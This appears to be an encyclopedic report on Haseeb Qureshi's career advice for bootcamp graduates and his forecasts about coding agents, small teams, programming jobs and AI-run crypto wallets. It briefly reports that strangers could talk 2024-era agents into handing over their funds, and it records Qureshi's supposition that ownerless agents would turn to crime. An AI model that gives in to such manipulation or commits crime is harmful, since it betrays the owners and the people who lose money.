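# Haseeb Qureshi on AI, software engineering and jobs

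## Bootcamp teacher, engineer and investor: the career advice he gave before AI could code

Haseeb Qureshi is an American venture capitalist and former software engineer who writes and speaks about how artificial intelligence is changing programming work. He is a managing partner of Dragonfly, which invests in cryptocurrency companies. Earlier he taught at a coding bootcamp, a months-long course that prepares people without a computer science degree for a first programming job. In 2016 he wrote a series of essays on getting hired that circulated far beyond his students.

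Qureshi's later forecasts concern two kinds of software that his readers in 2016 did not have. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text, which can also write and explain code. A coding agent is an LLM-based program that writes, runs, tests and corrects code over many steps with little human typing. Qureshi's opinion of these tools draws attention partly because he has seen programmer hiring from several positions. He started as a beginner with an English degree, became an instructor who watched more than 200 students look for work, then worked as an engineer at Airbnb, and now funds startups that must decide how many engineers they need.

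Qureshi started out in poker and had won almost $2 million by the age of 21, when he quit, according to the Fortune reporter Schwartz (2026) in *Crypto venture firm Dragonfly closes $650 million fourth fund*. By his own account, he moved to San Francisco in April 2015 to attend App Academy, a bootcamp that accepted fewer than 5% of applicants. In the eighth week of the 12-week course, a co-founder told him he was the top student in a cohort of about 40 and offered him a job as an instructor, Qureshi wrote in *My first job-job*. Three months later he was Director of Product. He left in 2016 to join Airbnb's anti-fraud team, and in 2017 he left Airbnb for crypto.

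His first public work there was disclosing a security flaw in Bancor, an early financial service on the Ethereum blockchain. Such services run on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money by fixed rules, without a court or a bank. He then went to the startup Earn.com, started his own company, became a partner at the crypto fund MetaStable and joined Dragonfly in 2019. Qureshi describes building Dragonfly with the Chinese investor Bo Feng, but according to Schwartz, Feng started the firm with another partner, Alex Pack, and Qureshi arrived a few months later.

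Qureshi has a financial interest in his own forecasts because he invests in companies that gain if he is right. He expects coding agents to let very small teams build products, and he expects AI agents to move money on blockchains. Dragonfly, where he is a partner, closed a $650 million fund in February 2026 and has invested in more than 150 crypto companies, according to a profile by The Big Whale. He also does most of the firm's talking in public, on the podcast *The Chopping Block* and on X. In 2015 his interest was in App Academy, which he called "eminently worth the time and monetary investment" in the same post that announced his job there.

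### How a bootcamp works, and what it takes for granted

Reuters, in *Some Coding Boot Camps Stumble in a Crowded Field* (2017), described bootcamps as for-profit schools that promise to teach, in a matter of weeks, the skills a professional coder needs to get hired. Students learn mostly by writing programs quickly. Two weeks into the course, Qureshi reported in *Coding Adventures at App Academy (Haseeb Writes Code)* that he was working about 90 hours a week and had written command-line games in the Ruby language, from tic-tac-toe to chess. He later thought the main benefit for a novice was the volume of practice, with someone at hand to criticize the style of the code. He told Software Engineering Daily in *Poker to Programming with Haseeb Qureshi* (2015) that he would have needed "significantly longer" to reach the same level alone.

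App Academy deferred its fee, 18% of Qureshi's first year's salary, until he took a job elsewhere. At the $105,000 salary in his first offer, the fee would have been $18,900. A school that charges this way has a strong reason to get its graduates hired, and its income falls when companies stop hiring beginners.

The bootcamp model assumes that employers will keep hiring graduates who are not yet engineers, and will pay them a salary while finishing their training. Twelve weeks is not enough to make an engineer, and Qureshi said at the time that he expected to leave the course having "barely climbed one step" of the mountain. The model also assumes that skill shown in an interview can substitute for a degree. His own job search shows that this was only half true in 2016.

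Bootcamps were failing well before LLMs could write useful code. Reuters counted at least eight, including the pioneer Dev Bootcamp, that closed or announced their closure in roughly the first seven months of 2017, and attributed the closures to a crowded field. App Academy restructured at the end of 2023, citing fewer interested students and a harder hiring market for software engineers (App Academy, 2023). Axios' *Triangle coding bootcamp closes, citing AI* (2024) reports AI as one of several reasons for the closure of Momentum Learning, a North Carolina school that had placed 400 graduates in 120 companies. Closures are therefore weak evidence about AI and better evidence that the business always depended on junior hiring.

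### The job search and the published salary

Qureshi described his job search in two posts in 2016. App Academy's standard advice was to send out applications in bulk, because junior résumés get few replies. He thought his teaching record would spare him that. In *Farewell, App Academy. Hello, Airbnb. (Part I)*, he counted more than 20 applications, and every company turned him down without a technical screen, the short coding test that usually comes first. (His website now gives a figure of more than 40 early rejections.) Former students then referred him to four more companies, with the same result. A classmate's referral finally got him a full interview at the genetics company 23andMe, which chose someone else.

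None of those first employers tested whether he could program. TripleByte, a recruiting startup that assessed candidates without looking at their credentials, referred him to other startups and then offered him a job itself. Yelp made him an offer at about the same time, and after that, companies that had ignored him hurried to see him.

The figures are in Qureshi's *Farewell, App Academy. Hello, Airbnb. (Part II)*. He completed 12 on-site interviews and received 8 offers. Yelp first offered $122,500 a year in salary and stock, then raised its offer to $180,000 after deciding that he was not a junior. Google raised its offer from $162,000 to $211,000. Airbnb offered $220,000, he asked for $250,000, and the recruiter called back the same day to agree. The offers he negotiated rose by an average of $30,671. Of the companies he approached by any route, 53% rejected him without a conversation,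 and none of his offers came from a cold application.

The $250,000 consisted of $130,000 in salary, a one-time signing bonus of $25,000 and $95,000 a year in Airbnb shares, which he could not sell because the company was still private. Press accounts simplified this. Business Insider India's *The Airbnb engineer who negotiated a $250,000 starting salary shares his tips* said he had pushed a starting salary from $120,000 to $250,000 in a few weeks. No employer raised its offer by nearly that much. The lower number comes from his earliest offers and the higher one from Airbnb, which raised its offer by $30,000.

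The story reached BuzzFeed and the front page of the programmers' forum Hacker News. Many readers told him that Airbnb would fire him for disclosing his pay. In an update of April 25, 2016, he replied that American law has since 1935 protected workers who discuss their pay, and that secrecy about pay can hide discrimination. He said he had published the figures because he gives a third of his income to charity and wants to be open about it, and because companies know far more about pay than candidates do. A decade later, the notes to an interview on The Luba Show described him as having been Airbnb's "most controversial new hire."

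The belief that he had talked his way in annoyed him more. He answered that nobody can charm their way through programming interviews at eight companies, and he wanted readers to learn to become good first and negotiate afterward.

### Finding interviews and passing them

On May 7, 2016, Qureshi turned the experience into a guide, *How to Break Into the Tech Industry*, which starts with probability. If each application has a 4% chance of producing an offer, the chance that 50 applications all fail is 0.96^50, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one offer. A job seeker should therefore expect each application to look hopeless and keep applying.

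To improve their odds on each attempt, he tells readers to list everyone they know at a technology company, invite them all for coffee and ask about their work. Instead of asking for a job, they should ask who else would be worth meeting, so that each conversation leads to at least one more. After enough of these, he says, somebody will offer a referral unprompted, and he rates referrals as roughly ten times as effective as cold applications. He still recommends sending cold applications in daily batches, since most App Academy students found their jobs that way. Small and mid-sized firms, and unglamorous ones, are most likely to take the risk of hiring them. A first offer from any company is worth having because they can use it to get others.

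Qureshi's long study plan starts with a Princeton course on algorithms. The reader then builds the standard data structures by hand and works through a book of interview problems. After writing out about 30 solutions in full, the reader can just sketch the method for the rest and check it against the answer. Qureshi advises anyone stuck for 20 to 30 minutes to look up the solution, but to count the problem as unsolved and try it again from scratch at least a day later. The plan ends with mock interviews at a whiteboard, because practice should resemble the real interview.

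Qureshi advised candidates to begin the interview by restating the question, then work through a small example and explain their approach aloud before writing any code. If they couldn't think of a fast solution, they should start with a slow one. He considered such interviews "poor predictors of software engineering ability" and said his method reverse-engineered them.

To keep up his students' morale, he told them a parable in which each person must search for some number of days, N, before getting a first job offer. Nobody knows their own N, and some people have an unfairly small one, but every day of serious effort lowers it by one. He had in mind two students who had each searched for 11 months. One got what was then the second-highest offer in App Academy's history, and the other got a single offer, from Uber.

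These are a careful insider's observations, but they come from an unusual sample. The students had passed a highly selective admissions process and were looking for work in the San Francisco Bay Area during a boom, and Qureshi had nearly a year of paid teaching experience. He acknowledged that he had been "very lucky" and told readers to prefer the advice of people who knew more.

### Negotiating the offer

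The two-part essay on negotiation that followed has probably lasted best. *Ten rules of negotiation*, a guide for programmers in the Tech Interview Handbook, still summarizes it. Qureshi begins by rejecting the phrase "getting a job." He argues that workers sell their labor and companies bid for it, so a worker should act like a farmer with a field of watermelons, who would not sell them all to the first buyer to stop by.

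Most of his ten rules follow from that picture. The candidate writes down every detail of an offer and stays visibly enthusiastic, but does not accept on the first call or reveal what figure would be enough. Someone who asks for $90,000 instead of $85,000 has told the company the most it needs to pay. Candidates benefit from saying they must consult their family, since a recruiter cannot pressure people who are not on the phone. When an offer expires within two or three days, the candidate should say plainly that it is useless on those terms. Every company that set Qureshi such a deadline gave him more time.

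He also explains that other offers matter so much because any one interview is a noisy test, and passing several is much stronger evidence than passing one. For that reason, he thought companies were being rational when they noticed him only after Google did, though some readers had found this absurd.

In the second part, Qureshi adds up what a company spends to make a single offer. By his estimate, reading about 100 résumés and holding 15 phone calls, 11 technical screens and 3 on-site visits takes 45 days and costs more than $24,000. A company that has spent this much will not withdraw the offer because a candidate politely asks for more. Qureshi saw App Academy students negotiate hundreds of offers, and employers withdrew only one or two. He advises candidates to give a reason for each request, and to ask for stock or a signing bonus before salary, which a company must pay every year.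 Candidates with no second offer should mention their other alternatives, such as graduate school or staying in their present job. When they are ready to decide, they should promise to sign if the company makes one specific change, and keep that promise.

### Which of this needed a market for beginners

This section sorts Qureshi's advice by what it assumes about the demand for junior programmers. The sorting is this report's analysis, not his.

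The arithmetic of mass application depends entirely on that demand. If the chance per application falls from 4% to 1%, then 50 applications give a 39% chance of an offer instead of 87%, and it takes about 200 to restore the old odds. Even these odds are too optimistic, because the calculation treats each application as independent. When employers in general decide they need fewer beginners, an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others, so persistence helps much less. The parable of N has the same weakness, because its reassurance depends on everyone's number being finite and staying fixed while they search. The advice to aim for small, unglamorous firms also fails if those firms find they can manage with a coding agent and the engineers they already have.

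The interview drill depends on employers continuing to test for it. An LLM can now write any of the algorithms on Qureshi's list, so being able to write them unaided has lost much of its practical use, though he never claimed it had much. Employers may still want to know whether a candidate understands the algorithms.

His advice on making contacts does not depend on there being jobs for junior programmers, and he still gives it. In *How to Break Into VC*, from November 2025, Qureshi told young people who want to become investors to pick a very narrow industry, talk to the people who work in it, publish what they learn and offer coffee to every investor who shows interest. His one change was to warn against general essays on the market, which readers would now take for "AI slop," and to recommend information that a person can get only by asking other people. His study habits carry over just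 as easily, since coming back to a failed problem a day later works for any subject.

Qureshi's negotiation advice falls in between. It still applies to anyone an employer wants to hire, but how much it helps depends on how many employers want that person. His strongest leverage was a second offer, and a beginner may wait a long time for even one when few companies are hiring. He made a similar point in 2016, when he cautioned that stressing one's unique value rarely suits "very junior positions," where candidates are hard to tell apart.

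## Forecasts of 2024 and 2025: coding agents and very small teams

On New Year's Eve 2024, Qureshi posted a long thread of predictions for 2025 on X. Crypto traders were then excited about "AI agents," social media accounts supposedly run by an LLM alone, many with a token for sale. Qureshi thought most of them were chatbots attached to memecoins, tokens that people buy as a joke or a gamble. Jakobson, in *AI Memecoin Craze Will End in a Year*, quotes him as saying they were "barely agentic at all." He called them "Wizard of Oz" agents because people behind the scenes kept them from misbehaving.

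Qureshi reasoned that a truly autonomous agent with its own money would soon lose it. Strangers could talk the LLMs of 2024 into embarrassing their owners or handing over their funds, so an agent that had not been robbed probably had a person supervising it. He expected the craze for these agents to last through 2025 and fade in 2026 as people grew tired of them.

The thread predicts that AI will take some people's work, but those people aren't programmers. Qureshi expected chatbots to displace many of crypto's human influencers, since a chatbot never sleeps and stays on message. He expected audiences to turn against the chatbots when they saw their favorite influencers losing their livelihoods. He also thought ordinary traders would lose almost all their edge as the big trading firms adopted AI. The thread closes with a joke about unemployment that differs between translations. In *Dragonfly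 Managing Partner 2025 Prediction* (2025), an English version retranslated from Chinese, he hopes AI will have replaced him within a year. In another translation, his readers will no longer have to work.

His main claim was that software engineering agents would be the ones that mattered, a point he said almost nobody was discussing. He argued that software is the crypto industry's most important input and that its cost limits how many applications and wallets companies can build. The Block's *Dragonfly partner predicts 'AI agent' craze will continue throughout 2025* (2025) reports his view that, with cheap software, a founder would need "$10K of AI cloud compute" to launch an application instead of a seed round (a startup's first large investment) of several million dollars. He predicted that self-financed projects such as the trading platforms Hyperliquid and Jupiter would become the norm,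 and that the number of new applications would "absolutely explode."

At $105,000 a year, the salary in Qureshi's first job offer, $10,000 pays a programmer for about five weeks. So he was predicting that agents would do nearly all the programming that a new company used to pay for. The forecast is awkward for a venture capitalist because founders who need only $10,000 do not need a venture fund. In August 2026, he listed what AI does to "my own job" among the things he was thinking about on his page *Now* (2026).

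He also predicted that LLMs would write most application code in 2025, and that this would help Ethereum and compatible blockchains. LLMs learn from examples, and programmers had published a lot of code in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum's smart contracts. Those chains also had well-tested libraries, which mattered because LLMs were still bad at low-level code.

### How the 2024 thread held up

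Qureshi was right to pick software over other kinds of work. Newport notes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that no other occupation got an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. He describes OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

It is harder to say whether LLMs wrote most application code that year. The Solidity Developer Survey 2025 ran in February and March 2026 and drew 1,095 usable responses from 87 countries. Of those who answered, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output. Monthly use could range from asking an occasional question to handing over whole features, so the survey supports the direction of his forecast but doesn't show whether LLMs wrote most of the code.

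Qureshi's prediction about founders did not come true in 2025, as he more or less conceded in *2026 predictions* (2025), dated December 29. He wrote that in 2025 a team still needed programmers of Hyperliquid's caliber to get so much done with so few people, which suggests that Hyperliquid had not become the norm.

### The forecasts for 2026

In the new list, Qureshi moved the change to 2026 and described it in terms of team size. He predicted "more small teams (<10 people) shipping scaled products" because coding agents multiply what each person can do. Exceptional talent would no longer be required: "you just need to be AI-native and versed in the modern agentic stack." He expected people to call 2026 the year of the agentic startup, his term for a young company whose few staff build products mainly by directing coding agents. He also expected the change to hit crypto startups "in a big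 way."

He was more cautious about everything else. He expected AI's main uses in crypto to "remain within software engineering and security" and the rest to stay at the prototype stage, including the wallets and agent payments he had been excited about a year earlier.

He did not define "AI-native," but Anthropic's *The Claude Code guide for startups* suggests how founders use the term. One says his company "runs as" an AI-native company rather than one that happens to use AI. Many say agents do the mechanical 80% of the work while engineers handle the cases that need judgment. The 80% is the founders' own description of their work, and Anthropic sells the agents.

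Qureshi had argued in 2024 that AI would ultimately favor defenders in security. He now expected both attackers and defenders to use it, with "many more hacks in 2025, but smaller sizes" (he evidently meant 2026) and a lower total loss than in 2025. He predicted that even small teams would have AI checking their code before release and monitoring it afterward. A lower total would still be weak evidence that AI had helped, because a single theft can make up much of a year's losses. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so losses could fall in 2026 even if security did not improve. The full-year totals can't be compared until 2026 is over.

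### Why smaller teams do not have to mean fewer jobs

A forecast of teams of under ten people sounds like a forecast of unemployment for programmers. Qureshi did not say that, and it does not follow from what he did say. The number of engineers with work is the product of two other numbers:

employment = number of products × engineers per product

Coding agents can reduce the number of engineers each product needs while increasing the number of products. As an illustration (not Qureshi's), suppose 100 products employ 30 engineers each, or 3,000 in all, and coding agents then let 8 engineers do the work of 30. Total employment would be 800 with 100 products, 3,000 with 375, and 4,000 with 500. Employment therefore falls only if the new number of products is less than 3.75 times the original number (30 ÷ 8).

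Whether products multiply that much depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If engineers' pay were the whole cost of a product and customers got the full saving, employment would rise whenever a 1% cut in price led to more than a 1% increase in products. Programmers call this possibility the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison expects to know within three years whether it will save his profession, but he does not say whether he thinks it will.

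Qureshi predicted that teams would shrink and the number of applications would explode, but he gave no figure for the increase in applications. His forecasts are therefore compatible with either more or fewer programming jobs.

Some of his later remarks suggest that the number of crypto products was not exploding. Nijkerk (2026), in *Crypto isn't losing to AI, its just 'capitalism doing its job'*, reports him saying that, to the extent "too many people" had been building too many things in crypto, the market was correcting it. He also said in that interview that crypto does not need many people "to build things that are world scale," and he credited this to crypto, not to coding agents. If crypto teams were already small for other reasons, their size in 2026 is not much evidence about AI.

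Small teams also grow when they succeed. In the July 2026 interview *MAD Society S1*, Qureshi said that a successful founder's job changes every two or three years, and described companies growing from three people to 15, then 100, then 1,000. He did not suggest that coding agents had ended companies of that size. A team of eight that reaches the market sooner may also start hiring earlier.

### Small teams and longer tasks in 2026

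Qureshi's central forecast for 2026 is hard to score because he set no number for "more" small teams and did not say how many users make a product "scaled." Most of the support for it is testimony. The media company Every published an interview on how two engineers ship like a team of 15. That would be a bigger reduction in team size than in the illustration above, but the comparison comes from the interview's headline and is not a measurement. The interview dates from the release of Anthropic's Claude 4 models in 2025, so at least one team outside crypto was already working this way before Qureshi made his forecast. Even in this enthusiastic account, people still have to decide what to build and how.

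The research organization METR has better measurements of what the agents can do. It gives models software tasks that skilled people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, about three months after Qureshi's thread, the time horizon was around an hour. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that it has had to keep making the test harder, because most tasks in its original set took human contractors eight hours or less. By the time METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026 that newer ones have since overtaken, the set had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

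Eight hours is a full working day of programming to hand over in one instruction, which makes Qureshi's small teams much more plausible than when he first described them. But a model that solves most long tasks only some of the time still fails often, and someone has to find the failures. METR's tasks also have answers that a program or a person can check, while people at a startup may not know for months whether a feature was the right one to build.

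Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are often skeptical of claims about AI, made a similar point in June 2026 in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, which Willison (2026) quotes at length. They used engineers' own accounts of their work to find out what slows software engineering down if writing code does not. They found three bottlenecks: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings that the first two require. Willison partly disagrees, since AI already helps him with deciding and verifying. He thinks his value now lies in that understanding.

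The essay also tests the claim that AI is causing mass layoffs. American employers above a certain size must file a WARN notice before a large layoff. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to the form for employers to disclose that AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none checked it. Employers may have reasons to leave the box blank, so the zero doesn't prove that AI caused no layoffs. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable agents quickly lead to mass layoffs. The form is more seriously limited as evidence about beginners, because a company can stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off.

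### Employment by age

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll data covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare employment by age group and by how exposed occupations are to AI. It finds no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025. That version also found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

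The 19% measures employment among exposed young workers relative to less exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19% of the exposed group's jobs have disappeared. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group about 11% below where it started (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). The exposed group would be down the full 19% only if employment in the less exposed group had not changed.

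It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other research that finds similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022 onward, but no company had a useful coding agent in 2022. Interest rates were rising sharply that year, and technology companies were starting to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A slump in tech hiring would hurt beginners in occupations exposed to AI even if AI had no effect. Brookings describes research on AI and the labor market as still at an early stage, and several of the best-known studies correlate employment with measures of exposure. But a gap that keeps widening through the middle of 2026 is harder to attribute to a shock from 2022, and AI now looks like a real part of the explanation.

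These data do not test Qureshi's forecast directly, because SIEPR's charts of the ADP figures follow a balanced sample of firms over five years. That sample leaves out any company founded during that time, including the agentic startups he was writing about. In terms of the equation above, the charts can show established firms employing fewer young engineers, but they exclude any jobs that new firms add.

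### What this means for a bootcamp graduate

Qureshi's forecasts do not mention junior programmers, so what follows is an inference from them and from the employment data. A bootcamp graduate in 2016 could write working code, and employers expected to teach the rest. Coding agents can now do much of what that graduate could, and the three bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor identify mostly involve skills people learn on the job. The total number of programming jobs could stay steady or even rise while a first job becomes much harder to get.

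Small teams may make this worse, since Qureshi had told beginners to look for jobs at small firms. A company that plans to stay under ten people has little time to train anyone, and one bad hire is more than a tenth of its staff. If the illustration's 30 engineers included ten juniors, the 8 might include none, even with four times as many products.

Some reports from inside companies are more encouraging. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, engineering leaders say in private that new graduates are more productive with AI tools and that mid-career engineers are being left behind. This may not contradict the payroll data, because leaders can only judge the graduates they hired. If companies now take fewer beginners and choose them more carefully, the ones they hire should look good. The ADP study also sorts people by age, so it counts a 32-year-old who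 leaves teaching for a bootcamp among the older workers who show no gap, even though that person is competing for the same first job as a 23-year-old.

The other option is to skip the job and build something, which is closer to what Qureshi was forecasting. Metacast's *How AI reshapes the craft of software engineering, with Yoav Tzfati* (2025) describes a bootcamp at which people who had never programmed built complete web applications without writing the code. After his first two weeks at App Academy, Qureshi had built only command-line games. The new route is much faster, but a finished application now proves less to an employer because so many people can make one. The application also earns nothing until it has customers. Being "AI-native" may be enough to start a company, as Qureshi predicted, but a graduate who needs a salary still has to find an employer who will pay them during the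 years of learning that follow the course.

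## Statements of 2026: which work passes to AI agents, and how soon

Qureshi's forecasts about small teams concerned people who build software, but in February 2026 he made one about people who use it. In *Crypto was not made for humans*, Qureshi (2026) argues that AI agents will take over operating crypto accounts because they are better suited to it than people are.

Qureshi begins by saying that after ten years in the industry he still gets scared when he signs a large crypto transaction, but rarely when he approves a large bank wire. Banks have had centuries to adapt to human error. Crypto users have to watch for address poisoning, in which a thief plants a lookalike address in their payment history and waits for them to copy it. They also have to remember old permissions that still let a program take their money, and they often sign instructions they can't read. He writes that people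 in crypto know what they should check every time but don't check it.

An agent doesn't get tired, and it can check a web domain or audit a contract in seconds. Qureshi also thinks an agent would find code more predictable than law. A lawsuit's result depends on the court, the judge and the jury, and a dispute can last for years. A smart contract follows fixed rules, so a program can work out in advance what the contract will do. Two agents could bargain over the terms, search the code for faults and formally verify it (prove mathematically that it meets its specification) while their owners sleep. Banks recognize only people, businesses and governments as owners of money, whereas any program with the right key can operate a blockchain account.

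Qureshi concludes that people will stop using crypto directly and will instead use what he calls a self-driving wallet, which an AI agent operates on the owner's instructions. In a podcast interview on March 2, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), he gave the example of an owner who asks for less risk. The agent compares 14 lending services and moves the money to the best one, and the owner may never learn which one it chose.

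The dangers he describes could also be addressed without AI agents. Fortune's *Crypto wallets keep getting robbed due to a basic design flaw* (2026) blames wallets that use a single key for everything, so that a thief who gets into the spending money also gets the savings. Keeping the two under separate keys would protect people. Qureshi himself told Bankless that exchanges such as Coinbase have removed many of the hazards for their customers. Bad wallets show that crypto needs a safer layer between people and the blockchain, but an AI agent is only one way to provide it.

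### The tasks and the jobs that contain them

Owners mostly check addresses themselves before a payment, without being paid for it, so automating the check removes hardly any jobs. But companies pay specialists to audit code for flaws, and two 2026 episodes of *The Chopping Block*, the Unchained podcast Qureshi co-hosts, suggest how quickly that work is changing. One covered a critical bug in the cryptocurrency Zcash that someone found using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The bug could have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins.

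Another episode of *The Chopping Block* covered ColdCard, a Bitcoin hardware wallet. Thieves had used a five-year-old bug in its code to steal nearly $100 million. Claude Code found the bug in 8 minutes, and an open model without internet access found it in 20 minutes for about $2. Whoever ran those searches may have known there was a bug to find, which makes the task easier. Even so, auditors who only check code for known kinds of mistakes now compete with very cheap AI tools. A person still has to decide what the code should do and take responsibility for the audit's conclusions.

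Qureshi came closest to naming the occupations affected when he told Bankless that, before accepting a smart contract today, he has to hire a software engineer to review the code and then discuss the risks with his lawyers. He said an agent could do the analysis in minutes. The evidence up to June 2026 did not show mass layoffs of software engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor add, in an essay Willison quotes, that most other professions are probably "even more cushioned," because software has so few regulatory barriers. If that is right, the lawyer in Qureshi's example has more protection than the engineer, since the law restricts who may practice as a lawyer but not who may write code.

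Qureshi asked what would happen to marketing but did not mention advisers or brokers, whose work includes choosing financial services. He credited the question about marketing to an essay by Citrini Research that had gone viral the previous month. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the essay as financial fiction in the form of a memo from June 2028, by which time AI has displaced masses of white-collar workers and unemployment has reached 10.2%. The investment firm Citadel published a rebuttal.

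Qureshi used only Citrini's point about competition. Many companies profit because people get tired of shopping around after three or five options, but an agent can keep looking. He expected most of the benefit to go to customers and did not discuss people who now work in marketing. His essays and interviews of 2026 contain no dated forecast of job losses across the economy.

Crypto companies have cut staff and cited AI, but the cuts may not be the first sign of what Qureshi describes. Coinbase cut 14% of its workforce in May 2026, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said AI was changing how the company works. Peers, a columnist at The Information, suspected that the layoffs had little or nothing to do with AI and compared such announcements to a template. Crypto had been in a bear market earlier in the year, which would give an exchange a reason to cut costs even without AI agents.

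### Why an agent cannot simply take a job

Qureshi told Bankless that the agents some crypto enthusiasts imagine, which own themselves and support themselves by working, would never make a profit. He argued that an agent running on an Anthropic model has nothing to sell except Anthropic's computing, which customers can buy from Anthropic, so it can't charge more than its own costs.

He was talking about agents, but the same reasoning limits what a person can earn for a task that an agent does equally well:

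highest pay for the task = cost of the computing + cost of instructing and checking the agent

If an AI agent can produce a research memo using $20 of computing and $80 of a manager's time to explain the job and check the result, an employer has no reason to pay a person who needs no supervision more than $100 for the same memo. Most of that $100 is spent because the agent is unreliable, so the limit falls as agents improve. Qureshi did not draw this conclusion. It applies to single tasks, and a job may include others that an agent can't do.

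He makes an exception for knowledge that is not already in the model. He said agents were "really, really bad" at thinking up businesses because their ideas come from the middle of their training data, while good business ideas tend to come from unusual experience. Agents have the same problem in trading. If an ordinary agent could make even a little money on a prediction market, he said, the trading firm Jane Street would run 5,000 of them and take the profit first. A person can still add something by giving the agent an idea that nobody else has given it. This fits his advice to aspiring investors to collect information available only from other people, though beginners may not yet have had the unusual experience that leads to such ideas.

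He thought self-owned agents would have an advantage over people in one line of work, crime, because nobody can put an agent in jail.

### Legal contracts and liability

Qureshi opens the essay by admitting that Dragonfly signs a legal contract when it invests in a startup. Both sides have engineers who can audit a smart contract, but they don't trust one to be the only binding agreement. Even when a smart contract releases tokens on a schedule, they usually have a legal contract as well.

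On Bankless he said people find law more predictable because they can't process code as well as an agent can. That is only part of the explanation. In the essay, his reason is that a judge "will do a reasonable thing" if something is wrong with a legal contract. Better analysis makes a faulty contract less likely, but it doesn't provide a judge to deal with the faults that get through. Formal verification doesn't solve this either, because it can prove that code meets a specification but not that the specification is what the parties wanted.

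An agent also acts for somebody. If Dragonfly's agent signed a bad smart contract, Dragonfly would lose the money, so Dragonfly's preference for a judge would still matter. One of the Bankless hosts similarly said that people who direct an agent will still want legal documents and credit cards. The essay's argument is strongest for agents with no owner, which Qureshi expects to turn to crime.

He treats liability as a point in crypto's favor. A bank would have to decide how to screen an agent for money laundering and who pays if somebody manipulates it, whereas crypto "asks no such questions." But regulators and victims will ask them. In The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026), Kirkley, an industry figure, wondered how anyone would recover money that an agent had wrongly spent, and who would be legally responsible if it broke the law.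 Arjun Mukherjee, chief technology officer of the payments company Mesh, says in PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for it. That answer is clear enough for a bank but less helpful for an open-source agent that someone runs at home.

Qureshi told Bankless that liability was a large part of why AI companies had not trained their models to handle crypto. Even if a customer signed every waiver, the company would still get the blame for lost money. He expected OpenAI to keep asking customers to approve each purchase, probably for at least five years. Card companies have a related problem because Visa's system for reversing payments assumes that a person made the purchase. He thought Visa would demand proof that a human was paying if buyers started disputing purchases their agents had made overnight.

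Liability therefore keeps people in the process, but possibly not many. A self-driving wallet would at first present a plan for its owner to approve, and an adviser or lawyer could approve an agent's plan in the same way. That protects the senior person who signs off but does much less for the junior staff who used to prepare the options.

### The debate with Kraken's co-chief executive

Days after the essay appeared, Qureshi debated Arjun Sethi, co-chief executive of the crypto exchange Kraken, at NEARCON, a crypto and AI conference in San Francisco. Both expected agents to manage money eventually but disagreed about when, and Qureshi argued for caution. Nijkerk (2026) reports in *Kraken's co-CEO could trust AI with 100% of his crypto* that Qureshi called an agent that handles money correctly nine times out of ten "unusable for actual economic activity" and thought 95% was also too low.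 He described progress as a long stretch of nothing, then something, then everything, and said the industry was "still in the nothing phase."

Sethi replied that the technology was improving exponentially and that people would find its speed hard to predict. Kraken was building agent-like features for its customers, which were weeks or months away. He accepted that agents would give attackers more targets, but expected defenses to grow at the same rate. Asked how much of their own portfolios an AI could manage better than they could, Sethi said 100% and Qureshi said 5%. Sethi also said he would put all his crypto into an autonomous agent within six to twelve months, or by February 2027 at the latest.

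Qureshi has the better argument about reliability, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each of a plan's ten independent steps right 99% of the time, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10), the level he calls unusable. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Sethi's case depends on the error rate falling quickly, which is plausible, but he runs a company that was about to sell the product.

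In his essay, Qureshi wrote that cooperation between agents was "already happening" and cited Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and Conway, an experiment in which agents try to earn the cost of their own computing. At NEARCON, however, he warned against basing a view of technology on demonstrations on Twitter. He told Bankless that an agent never skips a step or fails to follow instructions, but later in the same interview he said that agents hallucinate and make mistakes. He gave the example of an agent that mistakenly sent $40,000, instead of roughly $300, to a man begging online.

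### His timeline and the first year of evidence

On Bankless, Qureshi proposed separate timetables for enthusiasts and ordinary consumers, which makes his dates easier to reconcile. Enthusiasts run open-source agents such as OpenClaw, give them money and accept the losses. He expected some enthusiasts to have agents handle purchasing for whole businesses and hire human and AI freelancers. He dismissed claims that agents were already building businesses overnight, and thought models were six months to two years from doing several days of work. He expected most consumers to stay with products that require their approval.

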